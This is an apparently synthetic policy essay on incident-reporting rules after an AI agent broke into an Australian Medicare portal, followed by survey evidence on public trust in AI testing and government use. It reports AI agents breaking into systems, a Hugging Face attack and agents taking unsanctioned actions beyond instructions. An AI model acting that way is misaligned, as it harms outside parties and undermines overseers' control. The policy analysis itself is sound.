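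Security companies that test a client's network by attacking it get written permission first. A developer could likewise get permission from a few chosen websites, or let its agents use stored copies of web pages. It could not get permission from every website, and copies would make the test less realistic. That loss of realism seems acceptable for most research tasks, since an agent can learn to read statistics from a copy. When testers need the live internet, they can restrict what agents may send and have someone watching who can stop them. Testers have to spend money and time on these precautions, but without them most of the harm from a mistake falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part.

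### Who has to report what

Most existing reporting laws apply to the victim of an attack. Operators of critical infrastructure in Australia must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, and Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give providers of essential services 24 hours. Such duties would not have helped in the Medicare case, because Services Australia did not know about the break-in until 29 days after OpenAI did.

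Australia's plan would put the duty to report on the developer, which usually has the best records of what its agent did. Albanese avoided a direct answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed rules. The review's recommendation explicitly mentions "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents involving agents, so a rule based on it would probably cover the breach. The government had not yet said how many hours or days a company would have to report an incident.

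The British government had no comparable plan. AISI learns about incidents through voluntary relationships with developers, and the bill on essential services would not require a developer to report what its agents had done. In November a House of Commons committee proposed a new AI regulator, which might receive such reports, but ministers had not adopted the idea.

Federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. They include the accord that the main developers signed at the White House in September and the government's ten suggested practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that a Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman with questions about the July attack.

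California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, goes further. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a normal deadline of 72 hours.

But California's definition is narrow. It covers, for example, loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody and almost certainly falls outside it. Companies also report to California under the law, so a foreign government whose website an agent has entered would still depend on the company or American officials to tell it. The EU's duty to report serious incidents might cover more, though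 lawyers dispute whether it applies to models not yet on sale.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A common rule would benefit them by stopping a less candid competitor from looking safer than they do, though they may be less keen on the penalties.

### Whether to report first or investigate first

A developer has some reason to investigate before reporting. Early findings are often wrong, and an agency that receives hundreds of unchecked reports will miss the serious ones. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have this problem with reports from AI models. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from a public announcement before anyone has repaired it.

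The last of these reasons applies only to telling the public. Services Australia couldn't repair the flaw until it knew about it, and until OpenAI wrote to the agency, the portal was open to anyone else who found the same way in. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, 29 days was far too long to wait before telling the agency.

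OpenAI could have sent a short private warning in August and the details later. Services Australia went from an unread email to a confirmed flaw in five days, including a weekend, so it could have done much of the checking itself. The public could reasonably wait somewhat longer. The government took two weeks to make its own announcement, and the released messages show its staff were worried that OpenAI might go public first.

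A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the break-in, because OpenAI took so long to notice it. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look hard for breaches. Australia would therefore need to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report what they find. Its planned duty to maintain security controls during development could include monitoring.

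Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from searching for past break-ins. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going through old records that nobody outside the company could see, and a company that expected prosecution for whatever it found might not search again. The Australian review suggests protecting companies that report promptly, much like an existing scheme that limits how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyber incidents. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work. The two ideas are compatible if the protection covers accidents that a company reports quickly and the penalties apply to concealing accidents or ignoring an obvious danger.

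A report must also reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox in the middle of the night, and nobody at the agency noticed it for a day and a half. OpenAI could have phoned the Australian Signals Directorate's 24-hour cyber security hotline.

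## What the public thinks, and what raises or lowers its trust

Few people can inspect a classified test or read an AI agent's records, so most have to decide how far to trust those who can. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted rules for AI and independent tests of it, but most had little confidence in the government or the companies to handle it well. Ordinary polls record these opinions but don't explain them. Survey experiments, which give different information to randomly chosen groups, provide better evidence about causes, but the most relevant ones are about public services and foreign policy, not the testing of frontier models.

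### Rules, tests and national security

In 2025 Gallup surveyed American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed. But 79% of Americans also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and Gallup did not ask which rules they wanted or how much delay they would accept. The result is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular law.

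When asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% of people chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These figures add up to 157%, so many people evidently chose more than one.

Americans were less sure how AI would affect national security. In the same survey, reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 37% thought it would reduce the risks and 41% thought it would increase them. Some 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. But more people expected AI to improve the detection of military threats and the analysis of intelligence than expected it to make them worse. These views are consistent, because AI can help both a country's military and its enemies.

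### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon dispute

Support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on the question asked. Gallup asked about developing them, first in general and then if other countries developed them first. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) covers research and use in separate questions. That poll, conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February 2026.

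| Source | What people could support | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | The US developing autonomous weapons | 39% |
| Vigers and Lall | The US developing them if other nations do so first | 53% |
| Morning Consult | Developing and deploying them | 21% |
| Morning Consult | Researching but not deploying them | 49% |
| Morning Consult | Research and development to understand them and defend against enemies, even without deployment | 71% |

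A campaigner could quote 21% or 71% from the same poll. The 71% is less reliable because people were agreeing with a statement that gave reasons for only one side. Together, the answers suggest that most Americans accept research, few want the weapons in use, and some would change their minds if a rival had such weapons.

Morning Consult also asked about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, two days before Defense Secretary Hegseth's deadline. Of respondents, 53% would let AI companies restrict how customers use their technology, including by banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% would require companies to give the military full access. Among Republicans, 43% would allow restrictions.

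The second option went further than the Pentagon's actual demand, which was for all lawful uses. Some people who rejected "full access" might have accepted that demand, so the poll may understate support for the Pentagon. Also, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Morning Consult warned that opinion on forcing companies to comply could shift as more people learned about the issue.

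When Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%, and 25% were not sure. The 53% is also not evidence that people trust AI companies, because they can want a company to be free to refuse the government without trusting its judgement in general.

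### Confidence in the government and the companies

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. It also reports that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

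Opinion within each party changed much more than these totals. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats without confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and people usually trust a government more when their own party runs it. The 67% therefore probably measures opinions of the president as well as of AI regulation. Distrust of the companies also fell by seven points among Republicans and rose by six among Democrats.

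In a CNN poll published on the same day as Pew's report, 69% trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users, according to Good Morning America. That is ten points higher than Pew's figure for companies, but both polls can be right, because someone might expect a company to avoid disasters and still doubt that it puts customers before profit.

### Britain and the other OECD countries

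In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that their own government's agencies would achieve each of six good outcomes when using AI in the future. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% were confident that agencies would suit services better to individual needs and 42% that they would lower costs, but only 34% that they would be open about where they used AI and 32% that they would protect personal data.

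The OECD's label "very skeptical" is too strong for the 35% who were confident of none of the six outcomes. Confidence meant a score of 6 or more, so someone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question would count as very sceptical without expressing a view. Across the six outcomes, up to a quarter of people gave such answers.

Britain was among the countries where more than 40% fell into this group. In November 2024 the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) had surveyed British adults for two research institutes. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that around seven in ten said they would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it. People are not always good at predicting their own feelings, though, and the finding doesn't show whether they would trust the regulator that the law created.

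### What national-security practitioners think

A survey of people who work on national security suggests that lack of knowledge about AI is not the only reason people distrust governments on it. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 practitioners and experts, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that they broadly supported safeguards but had little confidence that institutions were ready to provide them.

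The practitioners saw AI's best opportunities in cyber security and intelligence, and 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. They thought the worst gaps in defence were institutional, such as slow responses and poor coordination. When they were asked whether operators could detect a misbehaving AI agent, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on how people set the system up, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

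Respondents disagreed widely about how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. That range gives governments little guidance on the size of the risk, though 87% of respondents put it at 10% or higher.

These 111 people were not a random sample, so their answers do not show what the whole profession thinks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey as a partner, and people already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer more than 70 questions. Even so, the survey shows that some people with long government experience share the public's doubts.

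### Trust in the technology, the companies and the state

A person can trust a model to write a letter, distrust the company that made it and have no opinion of the agency that tests it. News reports often combine results on these separate questions into a single claim that people do not trust AI. The state also has separate roles, as it regulates AI, uses it and tells people about its risks.

AP-NORC, a polling centre, and USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data, asked Americans how much they trusted information about the government from 15 sources. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reports that 11% trusted information from federal agencies "a great deal" or "quite a bit", down from 18% in 2024. The table shows this figure alongside results on other kinds of trust.

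| What people judged | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Vigers and Lall | 31% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions |
| The companies | Pew Research Center | 59% had little or no confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly |
| The state as regulator | Pew Research Center | 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively |
| The state as user of AI | OECD | 37% were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas |
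| The state as source of information | USAFacts | 11% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies |

The rows are based on different questions and scales, so readers cannot use them to rank the three. They do not show, for instance, that Americans trust AI almost three times as much as federal agencies.

Trust can raise or lower support for regulation, depending on whom or what people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found more support for regulation among people who trusted governments to regulate, but also among people who distrusted AI companies or the technology. Growing support could therefore come from trust in government or from distrust of the companies or the technology, and polling people only on whether they support regulation would not show which.

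*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical ways of governing AI with randomly varied features. Those who trusted technology companies more had a weaker preference for government over private authority, but they still slightly preferred government. The experiment did not vary people's trust, so it cannot show that trust in companies caused the difference. Still, the result suggests that companies cannot assume that people who trust them want them to regulate themselves.

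Trust in institutions may matter less to whether people support developing AI. A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that trust in particular organisations to manage AI did not predict that support. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, and the relationship may have changed since.

### Why support for testing is not trust in a tester

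In a Gallup poll, 72% of respondents said that independent experts should test AI. The question named no organisation, so the result does not show that they trusted Britain's AISI, America's CAISI or the non-profit METR. Some may have been thinking of university researchers, in whom half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in 2018.

Someone who supports independent testing could reasonably decide that none of the current or planned testers is independent enough, though there are reasons for how each is set up. AISI and METR both depend on developers for access, and AISI is also part of a government. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord will work for the companies they audit, and CAISSI's staff have reported informally to the White House.

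The question format may explain most of the gap between Gallup's 72% and the 22% who told Morning Consult that they trusted an independent board most, which would make the gap weaker evidence of this than it looks. Gallup let people choose several testers, while Morning Consult asked for the single body they trusted most. To measure trust in a particular tester, a pollster would have to name it, explain who pays for it and how it gets the models it tests, and ask whether people would believe its findings. The pollster should also ask whether people had heard of the tester before, because many would be judging it from the pollster's description alone.

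### What a fall after an incident can prove

Trust in federal information fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in AP-NORC's 2026 poll. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, even with a sample of 1,036 people, if the 2024 sample was similar. AP-NORC interviewed people from 29 July to 10 August, just after the attack on Hugging Face and while the news of Anthropic's break-ins was fresh. But much else had happened in the two years between the polls, so the fall can't be confidently attributed to AI incidents.

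The same poll contains better evidence on the cause. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), trust in federal information fell by ten points on health care, jobs and abortion, by nine on the environment and elections, and by eight on inflation. A break-in by an AI agent is unlikely to have made people doubt the government's figures on inflation, so the cause was probably broader, such as people's view of the administration.

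Researchers can estimate how an incident affected trust in an agency by comparing it with unrelated agencies. Suppose trust in an AI testing agency falls by nine points after a scandal, while trust in unrelated agencies falls by eight over the same period. If all the agencies would otherwise have followed the same trend, the scandal caused about one point of the fall. A researcher who looked only at polls on the testing agency before and after the scandal would attribute all nine points to it.

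Asking the same people twice also helps, because any change in the answers cannot then come from having asked different people. For its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part both times.

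The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, though the true change could be between a fall of two points and a rise of seven. The share who expected AI to harm the country also barely changed, from 42% to 39%. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, a change far too large to be chance. So opinion on AI could shift quickly when something affected where people lived, even while their general views stayed much the same.

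Annenberg's results cannot show how the summer's break-ins affected opinion. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked three days before the second round ended, and most people had answered by then. The second round began four days after the US export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline, but Annenberg did not ask about the order.

In Australia, it would be hard to separate the causes of lost trust, even with a well-timed poll. People who lost trust after the Medicare breach might blame OpenAI's agent for the break-in, OpenAI for its late notice, or the government for missing the break-in, and each problem would need a different remedy.

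### Experiments on AI in government

Random assignment deals with some of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how descriptions of AI affected 1,198 people in Britain. Each person read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. For each topic, the researchers randomly chose whether the text described officials doing the work or AI doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI texts also included a warning that the government might become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge AI's decisions, or that nobody could easily see how AI reached them.

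Trust in government was higher among people who read only about the benefits than among those who read about human officials (3.71 against 3.21), but they also felt less in control, by about a third of a point. When the text included any of the three warnings, trust fell below its level among those who read about human officials. The sense of having lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and between 66% and 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

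People were assigned texts at random, so the texts caused these differences. It is less certain how far the results apply to real governments. People answered straight after reading, and the effect may have faded within days. One of the two questions on trust was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which is close to what people had just read in the text on benefits. The warnings contained bad news as well as information about missing checks, and other bad news might have lowered trust too.

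Wuttke and colleagues showed that trust falls when people learn that nobody can challenge an AI system, but they did not test whether telling people about a working appeals process or an outside inspector would raise it. Such checks could plausibly win back some trust. The experiment also did not cover intelligence agencies, from which people may expect less openness than from a tax office.

Reassuring language seems to do little to raise public trust. In a 2023 Belgian online experiment by Kleizen and colleagues, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in government AI projects or support for them. Their existing trust in government and worries about privacy predicted their answers better. This is not surprising, because a statement of principles gives people no way to check whether officials follow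 them.

### Whether secrecy makes information look better

A government that classifies its AI tests might expect suspicion, but secrecy can also make information seem more valuable. Psychologists call this mental shortcut the secrecy heuristic. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) demonstrated it in three experiments on American foreign policy.

In one experiment, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when they recommended which foreign political candidates to support. In other experiments, they read government documents that the researchers had labelled either secret or public. According to the researchers' New York Times article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, these were real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. People rated the same material as better when they thought it was secret.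 They also judged other people's decisions more favourably when those decisions were based on secret information.

The label did not indicate whether the analysis was correct. If people use the same shortcut for AI, they may consider a "classified benchmark" more reliable than a published one only because of its name. But the experiments are more than a decade old, and they measured opinions of documents, not of the agencies that wrote them. Only 11% of Americans now place much trust in federal information, so the effect may be weaker, or secrecy may even make people trust an agency less.

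People can think highly of secret information and still dislike secrecy. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick reports three experiments run in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary foreign crisis in which the US government intervened, either openly or without telling the public, and rated the decision on a seven-point scale. They rated the decision again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

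Before people knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points, or by 0.9 if military experts had agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. Once they knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, while success raised it by about 1.2. Across the experiments, success affected approval 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy did.

Myrick's study is weak evidence that people will forgive secret AI testing if it works, because she told her participants how each operation had ended, and the public would rarely learn that about a secret test. A secret testing programme could get little credit for its successes, because the public sees nothing when testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer quietly fixes it. It could still be blamed for its failures, since an attack may reveal a flaw that testers missed.

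Officials can get round this by hinting at success. In two survey experiments, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found that statements from unnamed officials could increase support for military force by leading people to think it would succeed. The same method might work for AI testing, and it would work equally well for a failing programme, because outsiders couldn't check the claim.

### Public deliberation on security data

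People who answer a poll may never have thought about the question before. In public deliberation, organisers give a small group information and time to discuss a question before asking what its members think. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security used both methods to study how people in Britain feel about security agencies analysing personal data, including with AI. Its report, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), draws on a survey of more than 3,000 adults and a citizens' panel.

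Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults online between 31 October and 25 November 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population, according to its *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025). Tech Monitor reports that 79% supported the agencies collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, and 75% supported it to detect foreign spies. But 28% opposed using personal data to train automated tools that predict behaviour. Computer Weekly reports that only one in ten supported such tools. If both figures come from the same question, many people were probably undecided.

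Carter also reports, in *79% Support Personal Data Being Processed to Investigate Crime*, that most people did not know what powers the agencies have to collect data about them. The 79% therefore supported a purpose few would oppose, without necessarily knowing what the agencies may do to achieve it. Their support does not automatically extend to every tool an agency might justify by citing terrorism.

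Panel members questioned whether predictive tools would be accurate and fair. Marion Oswald, one of the researchers, argues that collecting data without consent is intrusive even if only a machine analyses it. An agency that expects AI to make mass collection more acceptable should take that objection seriously.

A citizens' panel is too small to represent a country, and its organisers decide which facts and experts the members hear. Without a similar comparison group that did not deliberate, it also cannot show how much the discussion changed members' minds. Its strength is that members can raise objections a pollster would not have thought to ask about. According to the OECD, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens in 2024 for a similar discussion of AI, though not specifically about security.

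### Whether governments should raise trust or earn it

The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* calls low trust a barrier to innovation and warns that people may refuse to share data for projects that would benefit the public. A distrusted agency may also struggle to persuade hospitals or companies to act on a warning about a dangerous model. On this view, governments should explain what AI does well and correct false fears. They have an opportunity to do so because a large share of people have no firm opinion, and the British experiment suggests that describing practical benefits can raise trust, at least for a while.

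The OECD suggests that governments start with services where the public already accepts AI, build credibility there and then move into more sensitive areas. This is sensible if governments have to show that each new use deserves trust. People would be misled if success with passport renewals led them to trust AI that selects suspects for surveillance, because it is almost no evidence of how well AI would do that job.

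A more basic problem with trying to raise trust is that an institution can gain trust it doesn't deserve. A "secret" label or an unnamed official can improve people's opinion of a policy without improving the policy. If a testing agency became more popular through such methods while its tests got worse, people would be in more danger.

The alternative is to earn trust by letting others check the work. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a later edition of the British government's survey, also uses this language in its aim to "earn and sustain public confidence". The practical difference is whether a government allows checks that might embarrass it. The US government halted most of its reports on individual models and kept the framework for early access unpublished, which removed evidence that could have supported its claims as well as evidence against them.

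Openness may not make an agency more popular. Wuttke and colleagues found that people trusted government less after learning about the weaknesses of its AI. AISI published its own testing mistakes, including unsanctioned actions by its agents, and may look worse than an agency that kept similar mistakes secret. A government that judged its agencies by their poll ratings would give them a reason to hide errors. It should want people to trust competent testers and distrust careless ones, so a fall in trust is sometimes the right response.

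The case for earning trust is therefore stronger, but it rests more on the value of catching mistakes than on proof that openness raises trust. To test whether openness does raise trust, researchers could show people the same summary of a secret model test and randomly vary whether they are told that an outside expert read the full version, and whether that expert found mistakes. About 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the expert's criticism lowered trust only in a badly run test, people would be using the check as its designers intended.
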